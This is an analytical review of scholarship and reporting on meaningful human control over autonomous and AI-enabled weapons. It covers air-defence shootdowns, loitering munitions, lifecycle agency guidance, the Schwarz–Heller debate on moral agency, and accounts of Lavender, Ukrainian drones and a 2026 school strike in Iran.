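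Most modern systems have a manual mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with the operator only on the loop. Bode and Watts conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, which leaves them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They call the resulting control "meaningless" in two senses. The operator often cannot deliberate at the moment of firing, because the system is too fast and too complicated. Over the years, as machines have taken on more tasks, people have also come to expect less of human control.

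Two of the failures they discuss happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and involved the Patriot, an American missile system. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both airmen. According to the British military inquiry, the software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew queried the plane electronically and got no reply, probably because the plane's identification equipment had failed. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

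The crew could have held their fire. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. But the crew did not know that. They had almost no independent information on which to base a veto, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them.

Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. The software had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, a commander ordered the launchers made ready without intending them to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired without the operators making any decision about the target.

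The other three cases in the study fit its argument less well. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain would have done better to trust the computers. He had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. In January 2020 an Iranian crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner with 176 people aboard. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it, which made the plane seem to approach from the wrong direction. They also reported that the operator fired after failing to reach his superiors. Much less is known about what the missile crew saw when they shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine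 in 2014.

All these crews had too little time and too little information about what was in the sky. Automation made this worse in the Patriot cases, but the crew near Tehran might have made the same mistake with a much simpler launcher. Bode and Watts also chose cases in which something had gone badly wrong. Their study cannot show how often crews correct the machine, because an incident in which a crew recognises an airliner and holds its fire seldom becomes a case study. It does show that crews can have formal control of a weapon used by well-funded armed forces and still be unable to judge the information it gives them.

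### How a switch came to count as a decision

A series of accidents amounts to a norm only if officials have come to regard this thin kind of supervision as acceptable. The best evidence Bode and Watts offer is a written answer that Lord Astor of Hever, then a British defence minister, gave Parliament in November 2014. He stated that in British operations a human assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons. He added that people also find the targets themselves, except with a few defensive systems such as the Phalanx, where "a human is required to authorise weapons release".

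In automatic mode, a Phalanx does not wait for anyone to approve each burst, so the minister's authorisation must mean something like switching the gun on. He may have been sincere. Parliament had asked about human control, and he answered in terms that made sense to people used to the Phalanx.

Switching on a gun may be a more substantial form of control than this view implies. A captain who activates a Phalanx for ten minutes, on an empty sea with missiles approaching, has made a serious choice about force and knows fairly well what will follow. Wood (2025) similarly argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can use autonomous systems to extend their own will in a controlled way that preserves their responsibility. Bode and Watts reply that weapons can behave unpredictably even within limits that people have set. Whether the captain's choice amounts to control depends on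 whether she can foresee what the gun will encounter. She probably can over an empty sea, but a Patriot commander could not in Iraq in 2003, when the sky was full of allied aircraft.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choices. They should also be able to abort an attack, which was the only requirement that the Tornado's attackers fully met. Bode and Watts wanted international law to make the three conditions binding for every weapon. They also supported stringent training, but warned that it would not solve the problem, since even a well-trained crew cannot question a radar track without something to compare it with.

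### Loitering munitions

Two years later Bode and Watts applied much the same method to loitering munitions in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). They catalogued 24 types and looked more closely at their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. A loitering munition may search many square kilometres of ground where people live and work, whereas the Phalanx, a ship's gun, defends the space around the ship, mostly against incoming objects that would not be civilian. The operator of a loitering munition therefore knows less about what it will find.

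Some of these munitions appear able to strike without an operator's approval, so Bode and Watts concluded that their spread makes it harder to know how much control people have over particular strikes. They also urged states to preserve and strengthen the existing standard, under which a person assesses each target as the attack unfolds. This usefully complicates the theory, because if operators habitually look at the target before they approve a strike, that habit is also a norm, and Bode and Watts want to keep it.

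The evidence about what operators did is weaker for loitering munitions than for air defence. The loss of an airliner or an allied jet usually leads to an official inquiry, with recordings and testimony. The wreckage of a loitering munition does not normally show whether an operator triggered the attack. Researchers therefore rely heavily on manufacturers for information, and Bode and Huelss's book cites a complaint that arms companies "play up" autonomy to customers and play it down in front of the UN. Israel Aerospace Industries advertised its Harop as a system that "searches, finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets". Azerbaijan reportedly used a Harop against a bus in 2016, but neither the advertisement nor the wreckage establishes whether a person or the system selected the bus as a target.

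### From control at the trigger to agency throughout

In 2021 Bode and Watts called the interaction between operator and machine the "decisive element" of control. They valued this focus because it directs attention to the moment of use rather than to earlier stages such as research. Bode and her colleagues have since largely moved away from that position. *Ensuring the Exercise of Human Agency in AI-Based Military Systems*, which she published with Anna Nadibaidze, Watts and Qiaochu Zhang in 2025, examines human agency over a system's whole lifecycle. Bode had already objected that the word "control" hides the machine's influence on the person. The word also suggests one person steering one weapon, whereas an engineer, a tester or an official who buys software can exercise agency long before anyone fires.

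The air defence cases support this change, although the study that collected them reached a different conclusion. By the time the Tornado appeared on the screen, other people had decided how the software would classify it, how the crew would be trained and when the crew's communications equipment would arrive. As one participant in Bode's next project said, if people do not exercise agency earlier, "at the use stage, it might be too late".

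That project produced a guide for armed forces and their suppliers, The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026). It defines human agency as three capacities that a person must have together:

1. to understand a system and reasonably foresee what it will do in the relevant setting;
2. to deliberate and decide on a suitable action in time;
3. to act in a way that can affect how the system is used.

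This definition is narrower than agency in general and more demanding than the 2021 conditions. It now includes time, as well as the power to act, which the earlier list had added almost as an afterthought. The Patriot crew had the third capacity because they could stop their own missile from launching. They lacked the first, and therefore most of the second, because the minute they had was of little use when they had nothing to deliberate about.

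The project takes its lifecycle model from a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, which sets engineering standards. The model has nine stages: decisions before development; research and development; procurement; testing; education, training and fitting the system to its users; political and strategic considerations; operational command; tactical use; and review, reuse or retirement. The stages need not happen in order. For instance, a weapon already in service may need to be tested again after a software update.

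Forty-nine people took part, with backgrounds in politics and ethics, technology, law, the armed forces and civil society. Between October 2024 and June 2025 they answered open-ended surveys, gave interviews or attended one of two workshops. The team sent a draft to the 21 workshop participants and revised it using their comments. The resulting list has 54 sets of practices, with 11 for the stage before development and only six for the two stages of command and tactical use combined. Some participants thought the definition of agency was mainly about the moment of use, but most of their own suggestions concerned the early stages.

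The project draws four main recommendations from the list. The first is to set limits early, for example on where a system may operate, for how long and against what kinds of target. Armed forces should also keep users and developers in regular contact, so that an operator who notices a fault can get it corrected. They should train everyone involved, including politicians, in what the systems can do and how people come to trust them too much. Finally, each organisation should turn the list into its own plan. Some of the practices are concrete steps, such as commanders slowing an operation down or having several operators review a target, and buyers paying for independent tests instead of relying on the seller's results.

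The project acknowledges that many defence organisations already follow such practices with other equipment, and argues that they need to apply them to AI as well. It gives no minimum for any of them, such as how many seconds an operator needs, and does not specify how many of the 54 practices an army could neglect before its control became nominal.

### A cheap modem

Workshop participants discussed a fictional swarm of underwater drones that searches for targets and reports to operators. They had to choose between drones that select which data to send and drones that send all of it after a delay. Extending this story shows how a purchase can limit an operator years later.

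Suppose a procurement official is comparing two acoustic modems, which send data through water. The cheaper one carries 10 kilobits a second and the more expensive one 40. The written specification covers only how many contacts the swarm can report in an hour. Each report is a short label, such as "submarine, probable", and both modems can send hundreds, so she buys the cheaper one and saves several million pounds.

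Six years later an operator receives that label, four minutes before the contact comes within range of his ship. He is an experienced listener and wants to hear the sound that led to the label, but the 3,000-kilobit recording takes five minutes to arrive. The more expensive modem would have delivered it in 75 seconds, leaving him nearly three minutes to think about it. As the recording will arrive too late, he has to accept or reject the label without checking it. Training him to be sceptical would make him more hesitant but would not give him any more information.

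The official met the specification, so she was not careless. The toolkit recommends involving users at this stage, and an operator in the room would probably have asked about the recordings. It adds that involving users earlier is hard because many armed forces buy finished products from private companies. The official may have had only these two modems to choose from. The toolkit warns that even senior commanders may think they have more agency than earlier decisions have left them.

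### Orders, bad faith and learning from mistakes

Bode and Huelss include obedience and orders among their examples of procedural norms, which raises doubt about what the word "norm" adds. The Patriot crew fired quickly because their superiors had trained them to and because they feared for their lives. The US Navy wanted the Phalanx because missiles had sunk a destroyer. Rank, money and the speed of missiles seem to explain most of this behaviour, and a feeling that it is appropriate may only come afterwards.

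Bode and Huelss can reply that their definition includes the chain of command in what soldiers consider appropriate. But if following an order always counts as following a norm, almost nothing an army does could count against the theory. A better test would be to see what crews do when there is no threat and no order to use automatic mode. If they leave the gun in automatic mode anyway, they have probably come to see that as the right way to operate, but if they return to manual mode as soon as they can, they were only coping. The failures that Bode and Watts studied all happened in or near armed conflict, so they cannot provide this comparison. The theory is more persuasive about what happens after the order, where it helps to explain why a minister could describe an arrangement first adopted to counter fast missiles as ordinary human authorisation.

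The toolkit faces a different difficulty because the people who contributed to it wanted to help. They took part in a personal capacity and cannot make commitments for any army. The project also assumes that the people involved act in good faith and do not intend to break the law. The Russian drone operators who hunted civilians in Kherson had all three capacities: they understood their weapons, had time to decide and could act with effect. The project leaves such people out.

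The project presents its work as a complement to binding rules, which it does not expect governments to agree on soon. Bode and four colleagues (2023) had earlier argued that a group of states could start negotiating a treaty outside the UN weapons convention, where talks were making little progress. A treaty would not stop the operators in Kherson either, but it would at least give others grounds to condemn a state that refused to change its practices. The toolkit is less demanding than Bode and Watts were in 2021, when they called for hard legal limits, and it leaves each organisation to choose its priorities according to its resources. Some participants saw the danger in this, and the toolkit warns against treating ethics and law as a checklist for getting a project delivered.

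Routine use can also reveal faults and lead an army to restore control. After the shootdowns of 2003, the US Army tried to make Patriot crews more vigilant. The engineering psychologist John Hawley led the effort and describes its lessons in a report for a Washington think tank, written after he had worked on such systems for more than 35 years (Hawley 2017). Bode and Watts acknowledge that accidents have led to changes in how crews operate, but reply that these changes were tactical and that the accidents prompted nobody to ask whether air defence should go on becoming more automated.

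That is a fair description of what happened, but armed forces may have had good reason not to ask. A slower system would let more real missiles through, and the people aboard the ship have a claim to protection too. Bode's later work also assumes that learning from use is possible. The toolkit calls for reviews after deployment, a recorder like an airliner's black box, and a culture in which operators can report honestly that a system does not work.

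Such learning depends on somebody noticing the mistake. When a Patriot missile kills two British airmen, their commanders know about the mistake within hours, and their government wants an explanation. But if software misidentifies a farmer's lorry as a rocket launcher in territory the attacking army never enters, the crew may record a destroyed launcher, and the routine that led to the strike will appear to have worked again.

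## The dispute over moral agency in killing

A crew that records one more destroyed launcher has followed its routine and sees nothing to regret. Bode and Huelss ask how such a routine came to seem normal, and the political theorist Elke Schwarz examines its effect on the crew's moral agency, the capacity to judge right and wrong and to answer for one's actions. She thinks technical systems for killing weaken this capacity, which may make war more brutal. Her opponents reply that soldiers under fire judge badly anyway, and that weapons that relied less on their judgement could spare many civilians.

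### Killing as a technical problem

Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) opens with a letter that the philosopher Günther Anders wrote in 1959 to Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had checked the weather over Hiroshima before the atomic bomb fell and later suffered terrible guilt. Anders warned that people could now serve "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they could not imagine and would not approve of if they could. Many people with so small a task would have felt that the deaths had little to do with them, and Anders thought Eatherly's guilt was the healthier response.

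Schwarz's book *Death Machines* (2018), which draws on Hannah Arendt, extends this concern to the people who debate the ethics of weapons. She argues that technical habits of thought limit the questions they can ask. If war is a matter of removing threats efficiently, people tend to ask whether a killing is precise, which engineers can measure, instead of whether it is right. In a 2016 article, she examined the medical language used about drones, in which "surgical" strikes cut out the "cancer" of terrorism. This language treats the targets as a disease, which leaves out the question of whether they deserve to be killed.

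For Schwarz, moral judgement involves more than applying rules correctly. Renic and Schwarz argue that doubt about who a target is, and whether he may be killed, leaves room for ethical reasoning and so for someone to intervene. An analyst might see a man digging beside a road at night and not know whether he is burying a bomb or clearing a ditch, so she has to consider what it would mean to be wrong. If her screen shows a red box and asks her to confirm it, she may never consider this, even if she has no special faith in the software.

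Someone who seldom faces such questions may also get worse at answering them. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's argument that people develop moral judgement through practice and can lose it without practice. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) calls this danger "moral deskilling". The idea is plausible, since pilots who rely on an autopilot get worse at flying by hand. But a loss of moral skill would be harder to detect, because there is no agreed test for it comparable to checking whether a pilot lands safely.

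### Systematic killing without hatred

Renic and Schwarz do not object to all order in war. Armies need organisation, and the law of war is itself a system of fixed rules. They object to what they call "intensified systematization", in which classifying people and eliminating them efficiently become the main concerns. Their argument has four steps:

1. Systematic killing puts people into fixed categories, which hide differences that bear on whether it is just to kill a particular person.
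2. It also weakens the moral inhibitions of those who kill, even if they feel no hatred.
3. Autonomous weapons are always systematic in this way, and they strengthen both effects.
4. These weapons therefore endanger restraints on the use of force.

The second step comes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes behind mass violence. Through "authorization", people feel that a decision belongs to whoever approved it. Through "routinization", they have fewer decisions to make and concentrate on the details of the task. "Dehumanization" strips victims of human status, and Kelman thought it also affected the killer, who stops acting on his own values and becomes "alienated within his task".

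Renic and Schwarz find all three processes in autonomous weapons. Operators defer to a calculation they seldom fully understand, much as they would to a superior. Designers, programmers and crews each do a narrow part of the work of killing. Image-recognition software represents a person as an array of numbers and calculates how closely he matches a category. This last point overlaps with Heyns's concern for the dignity of the person killed, but Renic and Schwarz add that the people who use the weapon lose something too.

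They support the argument with historical cases. In the Second Boer War the British hunted guerrillas in drives organised like a sporting shoot, counted a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared civilians off the land. In the Nazi camps the SS marked prisoners by category with coloured triangles. In Vietnam, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara, who had run the Ford Motor Company, measured progress largely by the number of enemy dead, which gave soldiers a reason to treat any Vietnamese person as an enemy. A former American medic called the result "a real incentivizing of death".

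The last case is the American drone campaign. Officials first justified it as a response to confirmed senior terrorists, but it later killed many people of little importance. An intelligence source said that a person under surveillance became "just a 'selector' to an analyst", meaning an identifier such as a phone number. Barack Obama said in 2020 that the machinery of the programme "started becoming too easy". Renic and Schwarz use the extreme cases to make a process easier to recognise in milder ones, and they state firmly that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide.

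This history is good evidence against the view that atrocities happen only when soldiers lose their tempers, but weaker evidence that the system itself causes the cruelty. The SS classified prisoners because the regime had already decided whom to persecute. Vietnam fits the argument better, since a measure that managers chose for its convenience changed what soldiers did. But that lesson is about what headquarters decides to count, and it applies even to an army without autonomous weapons. Renic and Schwarz also acknowledge, in a note, that dehumanisation in the drone campaign occurred mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts describe drone strikes as intimate and distressing. If so, the people who carried out the strikes kept more of their moral sense than the people who planned them.

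### Arkin and Strawser

*Still 'the human thing'?* (Coker, 2018) quotes Ronald Arkin's 2014 claim that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". Arkin's evidence included a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Schieman explains, in a discussion of Arkin's book, that because soldiers have such failings, a robot does not have to behave perfectly, only to obey the law at least as well as they do.

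Arkin designed software for this purpose, which he called an "ethical governor". It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon, and checks each proposal against prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the mission's orders. It also estimates the harm to bystanders. The robot may fire only if its orders require the attack and no prohibition applies. Such a machine would not shoot out of fear or to avenge a dead friend.

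An autonomous weapon would also avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already expect. Arkin's best example is the crew of the Vincennes, who expected an attack and reported that the climbing airliner was diving.

The campaign group Article 36 opposes the view that a ban on autonomous weapons would be morally counterproductive. Its *War criminality* (2022) quotes Paul Scharre's summary of Arkin's thinking, which says such weapons could be programmed never to break the laws of war and "would be incapable of doing so". This claim is too strong, because a governor, the software that enforces the prohibitions, applies them to whatever the sensors detect. A robot that mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier will therefore attack it without breaking any of its rules. The governor also could not stop a government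 that rewrote the prohibitions, although it could restrain an angry soldier.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser makes a different argument, about what commanders owe their own troops. In 2010 he proposed a principle of unnecessary risk, which holds that a commander who orders a worthwhile task must not expose a subordinate to lethal danger if a safer method would accomplish it equally well and no less justly. For example, if a remotely piloted aircraft can destroy an ammunition store as accurately as a crewed one, a commander who sends the crew risks their lives for nothing. On this view, anyone who forgoes the safer weapon must justify the choice. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that a commander does not avoid blame by refusing a tool that could protect friendly forces or civilians.

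Strawser's principle is hard to reject, but it supports autonomous weapons less than it may seem to. He was defending drones with human pilots, who are already out of danger. Removing the pilot's judgement would not save any more crew members' lives, though it might help if the enemy jammed the radio link. In 2015, Strawser, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins argued against autonomous weapons, partly on the grounds that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. His work therefore gives commanders reason to take soldiers out of danger while keeping them involved in the decision to kill.

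### Heller and the idealised soldier

Heller (2023), a professor of international law, makes the fullest attack on the critics in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that they imagine a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, feels no destructive emotions and reliably does what he intends. He uses decades of psychological research to show that no such person exists. People cling to the first estimate they hear, notice evidence that confirms what they believe, and stereotype strangers. Fear and lack of sleep make these tendencies worse, and Heller finds little evidence that training can cure them in conditions like combat. He concludes that autonomous weapons will in time comply with the law of war better than soldiers ever have.

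He would allow an army to use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of fighting only if the weapon can obey the law there at least as well as soldiers can, and he would require the state that wants to use it to prove this. He thinks weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but could take decades to meet it in a crowded city, or never do so. He also argues that the law usually depends on things anyone can see, such as a uniform or raised hands, because soldiers could not follow rules that required them to read minds. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as the case of two boys playing with toy guns.

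Heller is persuasive about recognising tanks and uniforms. As Renic and Schwarz themselves note, misidentification accounted for nearly half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. He is less persuasive about proportionality, because nothing visible shows how many deaths an attack on a target would justify.

His standard also leaves out how often an army attacks. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks, of which 10 are unlawful. With autonomous weapons, only 4 per cent of attacks are unlawful, but commanders order 400 attacks because no one on their side risks death. The number of unlawful attacks rises from 10 to 16 even though the rate falls. Renic and Schwarz fear this kind of expansion. Lawful killing could increase too, because the law permits a great deal that soldiers choose not to do. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, warns that machines which comply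 strictly with the law could conflict with its humanitarian purpose.

### The exchange in the Harvard journal

The *Harvard National Security Journal*, which had published Heller's article, later ran a symposium on it. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) concede that critics should not talk about weapons as if they were people, that many of the problems have a long history, and that soldiers are flawed in thought and morals. They also accept that the biases Heller lists make it hard for people to obey the law, and that putting a supervisor "on the loop" does not solve every problem.

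Schwarz and Renic deny, however, that the critics depend on an idealised human being. They argue that the law of war was written for fallible people, who can understand what a violent death is and take responsibility for causing one, and that a machine remains outside that institution however accurately it shoots. Heller had pointed to older practices in which soldiers kill without selecting individuals, such as "reconnaissance by fire", which means shooting into a place where enemies may be hiding. Schwarz and Renic reply that a soldier who fires into a treeline still understands what it means to kill whoever is there.

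They also examine his evidence. His figure of 94.78 per cent accuracy for object recognition came from the company that made the software, and his figure of "nearly 95%" certainty in detecting weapons came from a promotional video for a product that looks for hidden guns in places such as shopping malls and hotels. This is their most damaging point, because neither number shows how a weapon would perform against people who are hiding from it. Their own account of the technology is more dated. They write that AI is valuable mainly for narrow tasks in closed settings, but AI systems now do much long and open-ended work. These systems may still be unreliable on a battlefield, where the enemy is trying to deceive them, but it is now risky to argue generally from the limits of AI.

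Heller (2025) answers Schwarz and Renic in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He agrees that companies exaggerate and that states must not leave legal review to them. But he argues that if Schwarz and Renic only doubt that machines will ever do better than soldiers, good evidence should change their minds, and if they reject the comparison altogether, they would forbid a weapon even if it killed fewer civilians. He asks whether the source of an error matters "to a dead civilian". He also objects that they never explain why machines that cannot value life would make war more violent. That is a fair criticism of their reply, but *Crimes of Dispassion* offers an explanation through Kelman's three processes.

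In a separate reply, Marta Bo thinks it is wrong to compare soldiers with machines, because most armies plan to use AI alongside people. She adds that good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller grants that teams of humans and machines need study, and wants people in the loop only when the machine is unreliable.

Heller claims one advantage over his critics, that evidence could prove him wrong. This is true of his test for a particular weapon in a particular kind of fighting, but not really of his forecast that machines will "one day" do better, since it has no deadline and any failure can count as progress towards it. Similarly, Marijn Hoijtink argues in the forum by Csernatoni and colleagues that military experimentation is largely immune to failure because its supporters can always point to lessons learned and the promise of the next trial.

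### Coker on the human thing

Schwarz and Heller both treat human judgement in war as something fairly definite that machines will either damage or improve on. Christopher Coker, a scholar of war at the London School of Economics, doubts that it is so fixed. He takes his title from the Greek historian Thucydides, who called war "the human thing", and asks how long that will remain true as machines change from tools into collaborators. Williams objected that the "human" in these debates is a Western figure, whereas Coker follows the philosopher Richard Rorty in arguing that being human is an unfinished project.

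Following Latour, Coker holds that tools and animals can enlarge human agency without having intentions. Horses gave armies speed and opened territory for conquest. Researchers he cites think that the bow, which required more upper-body strength than earlier spear-throwers, helped make war a male activity, and he thinks newer technology is bringing women back into it. On this account, people do not necessarily lose agency when a machine does something for them.

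He considers Arkin's case sympathetically, writing that natural selection gave people biases that help them take sides rather than get things right. But he suspects that hopes for a "moral upgrade" may be wishful thinking, because the machines will be only as ethical as the programs people choose to give them. He borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between competence and comprehension. A smart lift can adjust its speed for its passengers' comfort without understanding what comfort is. Similarly, a weapon can be dangerous without being clever if someone has given it authority over life and death. He is most depressed by the prospect that machines will learn to make war by copying humans.

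In *Will War still need us?*, a later University of Oxford interview, Coker explained why he thought people would probably keep control. His long view helps correct the idea that soldiers once killed with full moral agency, but it offers no way to tell a gain in agency from a loss. A horse extended what its rider could do and left him the decision to charge, whereas a weapon that selects its own targets takes over part of the decision.

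### Results, or judgement for its own sake

None of these writers thinks that present-day weapons are moral agents. *AI and the future of IR* argues that machines lack the "reflexive autonomy" that moral agency requires. The writers disagree about why it matters that a moral agent makes the decision to kill.

Suppose years of records showed that, in one kind of fighting, autonomous weapons kill 40 civilians where soldiers would have killed 100, even after counting every indirect effect, such as extra attacks and officers growing careless about killing. Heller would use the weapons, because he values moral judgement in war only for the harm it prevents. Schwarz and Renic would have to agree with him if they objected only because they expected more violence. But they also write that the act of killing "is morally meaningful for humans only", and that a machine must not make the human decision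 to select specific targets, which suggests they would still object because they value human judgement in itself.

Philosophers have tried to explain what this further value could be. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare an autonomous weapon to a racist soldier who follows every rule. Many people would think it wrong to send him, even if he killed the same people as a decent soldier would, because he acts for the wrong reasons. A machine also fails to act for the right reasons, because it has no reasons at all. The comparison is imperfect because a racist despises his victims, while a machine has no attitude to them, and the commander who sends it may have good reasons of her own.

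Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, admit that critics have struggled to say why death by machine should be worse than death by a human. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked by other people, who can understand the value of what they destroy, but keep that right against machines. This argument works less well for conscripts.

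Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives a more modest account that is easier to defend, locating human agency in the power to refuse an order to kill. An enemy soldier may have no right to mercy, but it can still be good to spare him, and nobody can change their mind once an army has launched a fully autonomous weapon. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, where American soldiers massacred hundreds of villagers, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and some of the people they were about to kill, and saved them. Arkin could say that a lawful robot would never have started the massacre, and Leveringhaus could answer that a robot ordered to clear the village would not have intervened as Thompson did.

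Heller thinks mercy of this kind does more harm than good, because a spared enemy may kill later and compassion comes with anger and prejudice. But his argument is about lawful targets, and Thompson protected people no one had a right to shoot.

Leveringhaus allows that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of human agency, but he puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons. That seems right. Someone who would forbid the weapons in the case above has to explain to 60 families why their relatives should die so that a person can make the decision. Leveringhaus also concedes that the loss is smaller where people had already distanced themselves from the killing, as NATO's pilots did when they bombed Serbian forces from 15,000 feet.

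### What evidence could settle

Much of the dispute is about facts, but researchers have gathered little evidence. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller (2022) criticized the lack of systematic comparisons between soldiers and machines, and used two scenarios about telling fighters from civilians to sketch how such a comparison could work. Researchers could show soldiers and software the same recorded scenes and count the mistakes each makes. Such a test would overstate how well soldiers perform in combat, because they would not fear for their lives during the test. It could also overstate the software's performance if the scenes resembled its training data and nobody in them was trying to fool it.

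Researchers could also test Schwarz's theory. They could randomly assign trainee analysts to work for six months with or without software that recommends targets, then have both groups assess the same doubtful cases without it. If those who had used the software asked fewer questions, missed more children and refused fewer strikes, that would support the idea of moral deskilling. Schwarz might object that such an experiment treats conscience as one more thing to measure. But if she claims that these systems make people more willing to kill, she is predicting behaviour, and that prediction could be false.

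It is harder to find out whether safer weapons lead commanders to attack more often. Military archives can show how many strikes an army carried out before and after it acquired a weapon, but the wars will have differed in other ways. Leveringhaus similarly argues that the claim that autonomous weapons will cause more wars is hard to test, because nobody can observe the same crisis without them.

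No experiment could show how many lives saved would justify giving up the power to refuse, how much danger soldiers should accept to protect foreign civilians, or whether a soldier who spares an enemy has made a mistake. If that enemy goes on to kill two of her comrades, researchers can count the deaths but will still disagree about whether she did wrong.

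## Does the person who approves a strike still decide?

Leveringhaus values human agency in war because a person can refuse to kill. An officer who approves targets on a screen formally has this power, but much of the dispute about her agency depends on whether she has it in practice. Scholars who look for agency elsewhere in the system have a strong case if she approves nearly every target because she cannot tell a good one from a bad one, and a weaker case if she regularly rejects targets. The evidence comes mostly from leaks about recent wars and from experiments on people who have never approved a strike.

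### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli program for identifying suspected militants, in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. He relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and had used AI to generate targets, according to the text reposted by Progressive Hub. In their account, as summarised by Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point.

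According to a passage excerpted in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt this list early in the war without checking why the program had picked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. One source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement to The Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military's position was that the computer's data was only advisory and people made the key decisions. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed.

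The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent examination and its officers can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The sources are more believable because they described their own work and admitted things that reflect badly on them. But they are anonymous, Fortune could not verify what they said, and six officers may not be typical. Records of when officers opened each file and when they approved the strike would settle much of the disagreement, if the army kept and released them.

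The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent, based on officers' manual check of a sample of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, the program wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. This is an estimate of people listed, not of people killed, and it depends on what the officers counted as a militant. The 20-second check could do little to catch such errors. If 10 names in 100 are wrong and all 10 belong to men, an officer who checks only the target's sex will approve all 10 because, though free to refuse, she has no information that would give her a reason to.

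The 20-second pace also resulted from people's choices about how many officers to assign and how soon to strike, not from the program. At that pace, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Twenty officers spending ten minutes on each name would have needed 39 eight-hour days. In a 2021 book, an Israeli intelligence commander complained about a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, which suggests that at least some senior officers saw careful review as a problem to remove.

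If the sources are right, commanders made a considered decision, but they made it once for the whole list. After seeing the result of the sample, they allowed officers to use the list and accepted that about one name in ten would be wrong. These commanders had time, information and authority, while the officers who later approved individual names had little time or information.

### The last few hundred metres in Ukraine

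Pilots of the small attack drones used in Ukraine usually look at the target, because they steer by video. Jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, so Ukrainian companies make modules that let the pilot mark a vehicle on the screen and then use software to keep the drone pointed at it until it hits. Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 study for CSIS that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

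The pilot has looked at a particular vehicle and chosen to attack it, and the software carries out that choice. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the link is down, the pilot cannot call off the attack during that time, even if a child runs up to the vehicle. This is a real loss of control, but an artillery crew accepts a similar one whenever it fires at a target several kilometres away.

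Some drones may attack without a human operator. In October 2023 the developer of the Ukrainian Saker Scout told New Scientist that the drone had done so on a small scale. If that is true, no person chose the individual vehicles it attacked. But the claim comes from the company that makes the drone, and it is as hard to check as the advertised autonomy of loitering munitions. There is much better evidence for drones that follow a target the pilot has already marked.

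### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a higher figure of 168 children and 14 adults. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer recognised a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the attack.

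The US government has not published its findings or directly accepted responsibility, but American officials have told several news organisations that US forces hit the school. In September, experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile aimed at the naval compound next door. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the experts' report.

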